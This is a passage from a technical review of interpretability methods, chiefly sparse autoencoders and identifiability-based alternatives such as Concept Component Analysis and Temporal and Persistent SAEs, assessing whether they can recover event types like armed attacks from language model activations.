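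The newer models do not provide a clear event feature either. The "peace negotiations" feature at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "Continental", "177", "178", "Revolution" and "Congress", and it suppresses "183", "184" and "185". These words point to the American Revolution rather than peace negotiations in general. The layer 28 feature promotes words unrelated to its label, but it suppresses other words about as strongly, so the list may be mostly noise and doesn't prove the label wrong.

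The layer 15 feature is the table's best candidate for an event type. Its list is also weak, but four of the top ten entries are forms of "peace" and "dialogue", and two language models wrote similar labels for it. However, one of those labels covers "political actions" by governments in general.

The Llama 3.3 70B feature comes from SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire trained, released and described in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Besides "conflict" and "war", it promotes "event", "crisis", "affair", "disease" and "campaign". These are all nouns for a drawn-out episode, and the feature may be active when the text is about to refer back to one. Passage B, which mentions cancer and a "campaign of treatment", would be a good test of this. Neuronpedia measured the share of tokens on which the feature is active using chat logs rather than web text, so this figure is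 not directly comparable with those for the other features. The Gemma feature promotes "war" in English, Spanish, French and Dutch, so it isn't tied to a single word form, but it could still miss a battle report that never uses the word.

### Feature splitting

SAEs with more features tend to learn narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature in a small SAE that becomes "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. A hypothetical analogy for events is a small SAE with one feature for armed conflict and a larger one with separate features for air strikes, artillery attacks and ambushes. If so, an SAE's size would partly determine which event types it has features for.

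Bloom also trained SAEs of several sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the feature labels seem to show this kind of splitting. The SAE with 1,536 features has one labeled "conflict, war, and violence", which is active on 2.791 percent of tokens.

 
The next size up, with 3,072 features, has one for "political conflicts and current events", active on 1.233 percent.

 With 24,576 features, there is one for historical wars and armed conflicts, active on only 0.015 percent.

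The words these features promote do not support this reading. The broadest feature promotes "augment", "enhance", "efficiently" and "blackmail", and the next one promotes the same four plus "pretext" and "excuse". The two also suppress many of the same words, so they are probably versions of one feature, but that feature seems to concern what something is used for rather than conflict. The third feature promotes "lords", "planes", "riors" and "bler", which complete "warlords", "warplanes", "warriors" and "warbler". It apparently tracks the letters "war", since "warbler" is unrelated to war. Another feature in the same SAE is labeled "mentions of ceasefire violations" but promotes "ray", "pot" and "fry". Automatic labels are too unreliable for a series of them to show that a concept is splitting.

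One feature, for ceasefires, does recur across SAEs. In an SAE from the same series with 49,152 features, it promotes "ceasefire" and "truce" and suppresses "Lear" and "Leary", just as it does in Bloom's other SAEs. It was still recognizable even though this SAE had twice as many features available and could have split it into narrower ones.

### Feature absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower features together cover the broad concept. Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature remains but stops responding to some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with "s", but it did not respond to "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with s" direction. When they removed that part, switching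 off the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling, so the "short" feature had been providing the first-letter information in place of the broad one.

The sparsity rule causes this. Suppose a model represents a shelling as "armed attack" plus "artillery", each at strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. A single "artillery attack" feature pointing along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the same activation at a strength of 1.41, so the SAE has a lower loss if it uses that feature and its "armed attack" feature stays off. Someone who tested only the "armed attack" feature on passage A could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented an attack.

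Absorption arises when one concept occurs only if a broader one does, as is often the case with event types. Every artillery attack is an armed attack, for example, and ACLED's three levels of detail are built on such relationships. Absorption can affect event features only if the model represents both the broader and the narrower concept, and the spelling experiments cannot show whether it does. But Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and they consider their measure conservative.

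Absorption gets worse in larger SAEs and the mixing of correlated concepts gets worse in smaller ones, so changing the number of features does not solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring nested subsets of their features to each reconstruct the activation. However, the smallest subsets behave like very small SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found that these subsets mix correlated concepts more. For events, testing a group of related features together is safer than relying on the one whose label fits best.

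Missed cases matter more when an SAE is used to detect a known concept than when it is used to discover unknown ones. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovery, citing an evaluation with 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the activations directly. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, may therefore be a better way to detect a known concept such as armed attacks. SAEs can suggest distinctions that a model might make, which researchers can then check by other means.

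In one of their examples, an SAE trained on representations of whole news headlines learned a feature that comes close to an event type, labeled "Protests or actions of dissent". The feature is broader than a single word, since it responds to a headline about people in Mexico "Taking To The Streets" that does not contain the word "protest". But it also responds to a headline about the internet's value to protest movements, which reports no particular protest, and to one about "the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", so it seems to track dissent as a theme rather than a type of event.

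### Whether another run finds the same features

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting numbers. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

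By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, so an event feature with a convincing label may not appear in a second run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

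Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of those runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and mostly tracked surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels, compared with 11 percent for stable features. A feature that activates on many descriptions of an attack seems more likely to be stable, but the study did not test events.

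Feature stability also depends on the sparsity rule. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, 81 percent of features were stable and only 0.3 percent were unstable, but their reconstructions were less accurate. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs use this penalty, which is consistent with the recurrence of the ceasefire feature, although he trained them on different layers and did not repeat the same run. With more training data, the unstable share in the TopK SAEs fell but levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

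Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs cover much the same region of activation space, even when the individual directions differ. Features for closely related event types might follow this pattern. One run could divide attacks into air strikes and ground assaults, and another could divide the same region into attacks on soldiers and attacks on civilians. Both divisions would be reasonable, as ACE and ACLED can both be, but a researcher with only one SAE would see only one division.

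A match between runs is also a fairly loose standard. In the two-dimensional example, the directions for conflict and for "war with talks under way" have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so they would easily count as the same feature. Stability is still a useful check on labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, some features still had labels that scored well, but very few were stable.

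This check is needed even when reconstruction is good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million tokens had nearly the same reconstruction quality. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the features closely matched the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, such SAEs will converge on the same features given enough data. One condition is that only one set of features achieves the lowest possible loss, which the loss itself does not guarantee.

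## Recovering concepts from an assumed model of how text is produced

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few features, but no proof links those features to concepts. Several newer methods assume that hidden concepts, such as past tense or armed attack, jointly produce the words in a text. Researchers work out how those concepts would have to appear in a language model's activations, then reverse the calculation to recover them. Tests of these methods mostly cover grammar, translation and other contrasts between words. The closest result to an event type is a link between appeals and rulings in legal text.

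The attraction of this approach is identifiability. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a method as identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale.

Good reconstruction does not provide this, because different sets of features can rebuild the same activations. Suppose every activation is some amount of "armed attack" plus some amount of "negotiation". The features "attack" and "attack with talks" rebuild the activations equally well, since talks alone are the second feature minus the first. Sparsity can distinguish the two descriptions, because a report of talks alone needs one feature under the first and two under the second. But when attacks and talks always occur together in the same proportion,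 sparsity favours a single feature for the combination, as with the earlier "war with talks under way" feature. Identifiability theorems therefore need conditions on how freely concepts vary.

### Activations as a mixture of log probabilities

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a hidden variable with a fixed list of values, such as tense with the values past, present and future. Event types fit this scheme best as separate yes-or-no concepts, because a single "event type" variable could take only one value for passage A, which reports both shelling and talks. The concepts generate the text so far, *x*, and the next token, *y*, and may depend on one another in any way.

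The theorem behind the method, ConCA for short, is that a model trained to predict the next token will have activations of roughly this form:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*); … ; log *p*(*z*ₗ | *x*)] + *b*

- *f*(*x*) is the last-layer activation after the model has read *x*.
- log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*) lists the log probability of each value of the first concept, given the text, and so on for the others.
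- *A* is a matrix that mixes these numbers together in the same way for every text, and *b* is a constant.

The argument has three steps:

1. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of *f*(*x*) with a vector for that token. The difference in log probability between "truce" and "lawsuit" is therefore a linear function of the activation.
2. Under the assumed model, the same difference depends on how probable each combination of concepts is, given the text. It equals a weighted sum of the log probabilities of those combinations, plus some leftover terms.
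3. With as many independent comparisons as the activation has dimensions, the equations can be solved for *f*(*x*). If the text almost settles the concepts, the log probability of a combination splits into a sum over individual concepts.

The split in step 3 is the main advance on *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), whose theorem covers only whole combinations of concept values. Five yes-or-no concepts have ten separate values but 32 combinations, and recovering one concept from a list of combinations requires a nonlinear calculation.

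The theorem has three conditions. Diversity means that the vocabulary contains enough tokens with different output vectors to make the comparisons independent. Liu and colleagues checked three Pythia models and found that this condition nearly holds in them. Informational sufficiency means that the text leaves almost no doubt about any concept. Regularity means that replacing one next token with another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

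The last two assumptions may not hold for event types. For 27 simple contrasts between words, the remaining uncertainty in the larger Pythia models was mostly below 0.15 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Passage C, which describes a missing bridge and departing families, leaves much more uncertainty. A reader who thinks an attack is 60 percent likely still has 0.97 bits. Regularity is doubtful for triggers, because "shelled" as the next token makes an attack far more likely than "the" does.

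The proof also has a gap: it does not show that the leftover terms from step 2 shrink faster than the term containing the concepts. Liu and colleagues discard the leftover terms using a lemma that differences of a certain form shrink to zero as the concepts become certain given the text. The term containing the concepts has exactly that form, so it shrinks to zero as well. The formula is best treated as a well-motivated hypothesis that depends on the experiments for support.

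### Why a value near zero means "present"

Suppose passage A makes an armed attack 95 percent likely and an earthquake 5 percent likely. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.05 and −3.0. A value near zero therefore means the concept is present, whereas in an SAE zero means a feature is off.

The sparsity penalty should therefore be applied to the concepts' probabilities rather than to their logarithms. Suppose that one of 100 concepts has probability 0.95 and the others each have probability 0.05. The absolute values of their logarithms add up to about 297, but if all 100 concepts had probability 0.95, the total would be only about 5. An L1 penalty on the logarithms would thus push the method towards finding every concept in every text. Taking the exponential first turns the logarithms back into probabilities, which add up to 5.9 in the first case and 95 in the second,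 so the penalty favours the more realistic first case.

ConCA otherwise resembles an SAE without the ReLU step:

*ẑ* = *R*(*Wf*(*x*) + *c*)

*f̂*(*x*) = *Vẑ* + *d*

*L* = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)‖² + *α*‖*s*(*ẑ*)‖₁

Here *ẑ* is the estimated list of log probabilities, and *R* is a normalization step meant to limit overfitting. *W*, *V*, *c* and *d* are learned. The function *s* replaces the exponential, which grows too fast for stable training. The preferred choice for *s* is SoftPlus, ln(1 + *e*ᵘ), which turns −0.05 into 0.67 and −3.0 into 0.05.

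The loss does not force *ẑ* to be a list of real log probabilities, which can never be above zero. Liu and colleagues also tested the true exponential on Pythia 70M, limiting the activations to a range where it was stable. It did slightly worse than SoftPlus, with a correlation of about 0.70 against 0.73 in the test described below. They take this as support for SoftPlus, but it also suggests that the method's success does not depend closely on the theory.

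### ConCA against sparse autoencoders

To test whether ConCA's features track concepts, Liu and colleagues needed a separate estimate of each concept's log probability. They used counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one concept, such as "accept" and "accepted". If the theorem holds, the score of a linear classifier trained to tell the two sides apart will track the concept's log probability. They matched each of 27 such contrasts to a feature and averaged the correlations between the features and the classifier scores.

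| Method | Pythia 70M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, LayerNorm | 0.733 | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ConCA, GroupNorm | 0.729 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| ConCA, BatchNorm | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.763 |
| SAE, P-annealing | 0.647 | 0.741 | 0.761 |
| SAE, TopK | 0.585 | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| SAE, BatchTopK | 0.569 | 0.686 | 0.704 |

The ConCA versions differ in their normalization step, and P-annealing is an SAE whose sparsity penalty changes during training. The best ConCA version leads at every model size, but its lead over the best SAE falls from 0.085 to 0.046 as the models grow. The lead almost disappears with BatchNorm. Much of it therefore depends on a normalization step that the theorem does not prescribe.

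The scoring may also favour ConCA. The published procedure exponentiates the features of both methods before computing the correlation. Exponentiating suits log probabilities, but it turns SAE strengths of 1, 5 and 10 into about 3, 148 and 22,000, and a few extreme values can distort a correlation.

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the features for 113 yes-or-no tasks, using 4 to 128 labelled examples each. ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better in nearly all of eight tests where the new examples differed from the training data, for instance because they had been translated into French or had names changed. A classifier for armed attacks would need to handle such differences, since reports of the same war come in many languages and styles.

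Activation patching tests whether a reconstruction preserves the information the model uses. Liu and colleagues replaced 10,000 final-layer activations in Pythia 70M with reconstructions and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after. ConCA with BatchNorm preserved the predictions best, while the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs changed them most. ConCA's better reconstruction is unsurprising, because it can give all 32,768 features a non-zero value, while those SAEs could use only about 32 features per token. Because the test replaced whole activations, it also does not show whether any single feature has the effect its concept should have.

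The cleanest comparison used artificial data with five known yes-or-no concepts. The correlation with supervised estimates was 0.81 for ConCA and 0.64 for an SAE, so ConCA recovered the known concepts better than the SAE did, but still imperfectly.

### Why a counterfactual pair for events is hard to write

The 27 contrasts are all between single words, and include verb endings ("add" and "adding"), translations ("April" and "avril"), countries and capitals, and male and female nouns. Liu and colleagues later added 23 more, such as "happy" and "sad", for sentiment, toxicity, factuality, politeness and similar properties. None of the 50 contrasts is an event type. Some word pairs also match their concepts only loosely, such as "oxygen" and "magic-power" for factual and nonfactual.

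A word pair can isolate plurality because "album" and "albums" share nearly everything else. An event type is harder to isolate because it affects the whole sentence, including who takes part and what can plausibly follow. Three attempts to change one event in passage A show this difficulty.

| Edit to passage A | What else changes |
|---|---|
| "three days of shelling" becomes "three days of talks" | The tone is calmer, and "truce" still implies that there was fighting. |
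| "three days of shelling" becomes "three days of flooding" | The topic shifts to disaster, and the truce has no explanation. |
| "envoys … met in Geneva and agreed to a truce" becomes "troops … clashed near Geneva and broke a truce" | The participants, the place and the outcome all change. |

A classifier trained on many pairs of the first kind could learn to separate the two sides perfectly by detecting violence, bad news or the word "shelling". Language models can write such pairs in bulk. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) prompts a model to change one listed concept, keep the others the same, and then judge whether the result is coherent. The coherence check might catch the unexplained truce after a flood, but it would probably pass the version with three days of talks, which reads naturally even though it changes several things at once.

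Joshi and colleagues do not need pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. Their sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between two activations, so whatever the two texts share cancels out. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", where three of five concepts change. Nobody has to label which three. Training fits the differences across all pairs using as few concept changes per pair as possible, and they prove that under their assumptions this recovers the individual concepts.

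One assumption is that no two concepts always change together. In ordinary news, armed attacks and words like "shelling" nearly always do. The training pairs would have to include texts that use the vocabulary of war but describe no attack, like passage B, and texts that describe an attack with little of that vocabulary, like "Soldiers burned the village". Such texts are much easier to collect than perfect counterfactual pairs, but Joshi and colleagues did not apply the method to events.

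### Concepts that follow or accompany others

In reports of real events, one event often leads to another, such as fighting to talks. *Priors in Time* (2025) contains a proof that ordinary SAEs implicitly assume the opposite, treating the concepts on each token as independent of those on earlier tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, drop this assumption and learn the links between concepts along with the concepts themselves. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

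*h*ₜ = *Gz*ₜ

*z*ₜ = *B*₁*z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *B*₂₀*z*ₜ₋₂₀ + *Mz*ₜ + *e*ₜ

- *h*ₜ is the activation on token *t*, and *z*ₜ lists the strengths of the concepts there.
- *G* turns concepts into activations.
- *B*₁ to *B*₂₀ contain the time-delayed links, from concepts on each of the 20 previous tokens.
- *M* contains the instantaneous links, between concepts on the same token.
- *e*ₜ is whatever is new on token *t*.

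In passage A, "truce" comes twelve words after "shelling". Suppose each word is one token, *B*₁₂ has a link of 0.3 from armed attack to negotiation, and "shelling" has an attack strength of 2. The link then adds 0.6 to the negotiation strength at "truce", regardless of what "truce" itself contributes. Training keeps *B*, *M* and *e* small or sparse, so that only links that help explain the activations remain.

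Song and colleagues build on an existing theorem about time series. Under its conditions, the method recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, and which concepts influence which. The probabilities must be smooth and never zero, and past concepts must affect later ones in enough different ways. The links must also be sparse, so that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. Attacks, deaths and displacement occur together so often in war reports that they might break this rule. Recovering the direction of links also requires any two directly linked concepts on the same token to have different sets of earlier influences.

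In practice, Song and colleagues use TopK, which doesn't meet the smoothness condition. Their main examples also use 3,072 features for activations of 768 numbers, so the simplest version of the proof, which requires these two counts to be equal, does not apply. They rely on sparsity to fill this gap.

For Pythia 160M, the method found a time-delayed link from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed" in American legal text. Song and colleagues measured how clearly such a link stands out by dividing its strength by the standard deviation of all link strengths. The baseline was a standard SAE followed by a regression that predicted each feature from earlier ones.

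| Text | Song and colleagues | SAE with regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML code | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The size of the advantage is uncertain. An appendix gives 20.02 against 2.39 for what appears to be the legal comparison, which would reduce the ratio from about 37 to 8. A method also scores better if it has few links, because a matrix that is mostly zeros has a small standard deviation. Song and colleagues penalize non-zero links in their own method but mention no such penalty for the baseline.

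On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the method performed about as well as ordinary SAEs.

| Measure | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | 0.0110 | 0.0097 | 0.0108 |
| Accuracy at detecting known concepts | 0.656 | 0.714 | 0.674 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.0141 | 0.0280 | 0.0139 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.679 | 0.682 | 0.688 |

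The TopK SAE was better at detecting known concepts, which matters most for finding a given event type. The numbers in the last column are also identical to an appendix's results for a simplified version of the method with no time-delayed links, so the comparison probably does not show how the full method performs.

### A sequence of events or a fixed phrase?

Appeal is one of the 33 event subtypes in ACE. A higher court can affirm a ruling only after someone has appealed, so the link from "appeals" to "affirmed" might reflect legal procedure. It might equally reflect the layout of court documents, where "APPEALS" appears in the heading and "AFFIRMED" gives the result. Song and colleagues chose their legal test texts because the texts began with "appeals" and ended with "affirmed", so results on these texts can't show which explanation is right.

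Other sentences could help show whether a feature represents the events or just particular words. "The company asked a higher court to overturn the verdict, and the judges let it stand" describes the same sequence without using "appealed" or "affirmed". An appeal can also end with "reversed", so a feature for the outcome of appeals should respond to both results. Word order provides another test, since the later event comes first in "The court affirmed the verdict that the company had appealed". The model's time-delayed links run only forwards through the text, so they could capture the order of events only where writers report them in that order. Passage A follows that order, but "The two sides agreed to a truce after three days of shelling" mentions the truce before the shelling.

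The other links suggest that layout and set phrases are the better explanation. One connects the dashes above a forwarded email to words like "thanks", and another connects nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the clearest links tend to follow explicit syntax, and they leave more abstract ones to future work.

The features are also hard to name. In different examples, feature 2592 stands for a place, the words "decision", "observance", "research" and "magazine", and a "module" in computer code. Song and colleagues note that interpretations may vary between cases. But a link between features has a clear meaning only if the features do, and feature 2592 seems to respond to several unrelated things.

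### What identifiability theorems guarantee

An identifiability theorem guarantees that the learned features match the hidden concepts, up to order and scale, if those concepts produced the activations in the assumed way and training finds the best solution. The theorem does not name the features, so someone still has to find out whether feature 700 is "armed attack" or "bad news". It also cannot show that the assumed model is right. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), for example, assumes a tree in which each hidden variable at the lowest level produces two neighbouring tokens, each variable at the next level produces two of those variables, and so on. A variable five levels above the tokens covers 32 of them, about the length of a sentence that reports an event. In Song and colleagues' model, concepts instead influence one another from token to token, and a proof about one model does not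 apply to the other.

The guarantees for language models are also limited. Liu and colleagues' theorem covers only the mixture of log probabilities. Separating the mixture into individual concepts requires further conditions on the matrix *A*, and they say it is unclear whether those conditions hold. Joshi and colleagues prove that individual concepts can be recovered, but only if the number of concepts that vary across the pairs does not exceed the number of dimensions, which is typically around a thousand.

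Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose as a minimum test that two training runs should learn nearly the same features and activate them on the same texts. This test requires no knowledge of the true concepts. They prove that learning the same features does not guarantee the same activations. Suppose an SAE has the directions (1, 0) for attack, (0, 1) for talks and (0.71, 0.71) for attack with talks. The activation (2, 1) is then 2 parts attack plus 1 part talks, but also 1 part attack plus 1.41 parts of the combined feature. Both sums use two features and fit the activation perfectly, so two encoders using these directions could disagree about whether the talks feature is active.

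Nelson and colleagues show that this ambiguity nearly disappears if reconstruction is accurate, features that occur together have distinct enough directions, and their combinations vary enough. They then changed the SAE design to meet these conditions. On artificial data, the full set of changes raised the overlap between the features active in two runs from 0.11 to 0.997, where 1 means identical. On Pythia 160M, the same changes lowered it slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38. Just allowing negative feature strengths raised it to 0.63, so two runs shared about 31 of the 40 features active on a typical token. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still called identifiability "a stubborn issue in SAEs". One remedy it describes is to retrain the language model so that its features no longer overlap. This makes the features recoverable, but they are then features of the altered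 model, not the original.

A physical experiment shows how badly recovery can fail when assumptions do not hold. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, photographed a light source through two rotating filters. They knew the five settings behind every image, three for colour and two for the filters' angles, and tested whether methods with identifiability theorems could recover them. None did so consistently. One method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, probably because its theory did not account for noise in real cameras and lamps. These methods differ from ConCA and Song and colleagues' model, but text is surely harder to describe than five settings. Gamella and colleagues could detect the failure because they knew the true settings, whereas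 nobody has a list of the true concepts behind a news report.

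## Methods for concepts that last over many words

Ordinary SAEs ignore the order of tokens, but writers usually describe an event over a clause or several sentences. In passage A, the talks start at "met" and lead to a truce seven words later. Newer methods look for features that last across spans like this. They find many, but most seem to follow the topic. Only one of the studies below tested what happens when one event ends and another begins within the same story.

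### What ordinary SAEs leave out

A token's activation depends heavily on the text before it. In *Priors in Time*, the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variation in the current activation. *Priors in Time* also separated the activations of Gemma 2 2B into a slow part, which changes gradually across a text, and a fast part, which changes from token to token. The features of ordinary SAEs were more similar to the fast part (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the slow part (at most 0.37).

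Many SAE features also depend on a handful of words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30 to 78 percent of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 vocabulary tokens. An attack feature of this kind might respond to "shelled" and "bombed" and be inactive for the rest of each sentence, even if the model still represents the attack there.

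### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, divide an SAE's features into two groups. The high-level group is meant for meaning that lasts, and the low-level group for details that change from word to word, such as grammar. Training minimises three terms. The first two are reconstruction errors, as in Matryoshka SAEs:

‖*h* − (*D*′*g* + *c*)‖² + ‖*h* − (*Dz* + *c*)‖²

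Here *h*, *z*, *D* and *c* are as in the earlier SAE equations, *g* is the high-level part of *z*, and *D*′ contains the matching columns of *D*. The high-level features are therefore trained to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, and the low-level features to reconstruct what remains.

The third term, called contrastive, makes the high-level features agree on adjacent tokens. Each training batch contains *N* pairs of adjacent tokens, mostly from different texts. For pair *i*, the term is

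−log [ exp *s*(*g*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) / ( exp *s*(*g*ᵢ, *p*₁) + … + exp *s*(*g*ᵢ, *p*ₙ) ) ]

- *g*ᵢ lists the high-level strengths on the later token of the pair.
- *p*ᵢ lists them on the earlier token, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the earlier tokens of all *N* pairs.
- *s* is cosine similarity.

The full version averages this over the batch and adds a mirror image that starts from the earlier tokens.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs. If a token's high-level features have a similarity of 0.9 with its neighbour's and 0.1 with the other text's, the term is about 0.37. Features that never changed would have a similarity of 1 with both, and the term would rise to 0.69. The comparison with other texts thus stops the SAE from making every high-level feature constant. No part of the loss measures meaning, so the method relies on the assumption that meaning changes slowly and grammar quickly.

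Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma2-2b, with about 16,000 features each, 20 percent of them high-level. The extra term reduced accuracy only slightly. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variation in activations, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE.

They then trained probes on the features, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The probes for meaning predicted the question's subject, such as "High School European History". Those for context predicted which question a token came from, and those for grammar predicted the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAEs did clearly better than the other two types on meaning and context, and about as well on grammar. On Pythia, changing the design altered the accuracy of five-feature probes as follows.

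| Change to the Temporal SAE | Meaning | Context | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain penalty on differences between neighbours replaces the contrastive term | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| The comparison uses a random earlier token, up to about 25 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the features are high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |

The contrastive term clearly contributes to the result. But "meaning" in these tests is what researchers in this area usually call topic. A probe can separate European history from medicine without separating battles from treaties, since European history includes both.

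In the best-known demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and plotted the eight most active features. Different Temporal SAE features switched on and off at the joins and stayed fairly steady in between, while the features of ordinary SAEs fluctuated or remained on throughout. Some Temporal SAE features also stayed active in later, unrelated texts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model retains the earlier context. If so, a feature for armed attack could remain active after an article changes subject, and its activation would not reliably indicate that the current sentence describes an attack.

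A few of the high-level features have labels that sound closer to event types. In a collection of paired chatbot replies, the features labeled "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" were more active on the replies people rejected. However, Bhalla and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole reply, so the result does not show whether these features respond to a reported act of violence or to violence as a theme.

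### Persistent SAEs

Temporal SAEs require researchers to decide in advance how many features should last over many words. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead proposes learning a timescale for each feature during training.

Luo and colleagues first checked whether ordinary SAE features already last. When a feature becomes active, the model's activation extends further than usual along that feature's direction. They measured how much of this excess remained some number of tokens later. As a control, they built shuffled documents by joining sentences from different sources, which keeps each sentence intact but removes any continuing subject.

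The excess faded roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in shuffled ones. By these curves, the excess after 64 tokens is about 26 percent of its value after one token in natural documents, but 2 or 3 percent in shuffled ones. Most of the long-range persistence therefore comes from what sentences in a document have in common. That could equally be a continuing event or a continuing topic, since the control removes both.

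A Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state, *m*, as well as its usual strength, *z*:

*m*ₜ = *λm*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ₜ

The decoder rebuilds the activation from *m*. Each feature has its own *λ*, between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts to improve the reconstruction. The state follows the current token when *λ* is near 0, but changes slowly and averages over many tokens when *λ* is near 1.

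Most features decay quickly. In Pythia-160M, the median *λ* was about 0.13, which means that a feature's state loses 87 percent of its value in one token unless the feature is active again. Even the slowest-decaying published example, with a *λ* of 0.918, loses half its value in about eight tokens. The text must therefore keep reactivating a feature for it to last a paragraph.

Luo and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the same two models and layers as Bhalla and colleagues. On Gemma, the Persistent SAE explained 73 percent of the variation, as much as a BatchTopK SAE. They also spliced together exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. The probe scored 0.80 with the slowest 1 percent of features, 0.56 with a random 1 percent, and 0.83 with all the features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking features by *λ* therefore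 picks out, without any labels, a small set that holds most of the information about the subject.

Luo and colleagues recovered even more of that information with a much simpler method. They averaged all the features of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE over time, with a *λ* of 0.9, and the full set scored 0.91. However, the averaged features reconstructed the activations poorly, explaining at most 33 percent of the variation, and a random 1 percent of them scored only 0.64. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the subject in a few features while still describing the activations well.

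One of its slow features on Gemma is labelled "text related to conflict, violence, and ethnic tensions" and has a *λ* of 0.824. The published example mentions "self-determination for Katanga" and a separatist group. These are a cause and a participant, not an attack, so the feature looks like another topic. Other slow features are labelled as cosmology, microbial ecology and personal growth. Slow features are also harder to label. Automatic labels predicted the activity of Gemma's slow features with a score of 0.79, against 0.89 for the fast ones, perhaps because slow features are relatively more active on punctuation and conjunctions than on nouns.

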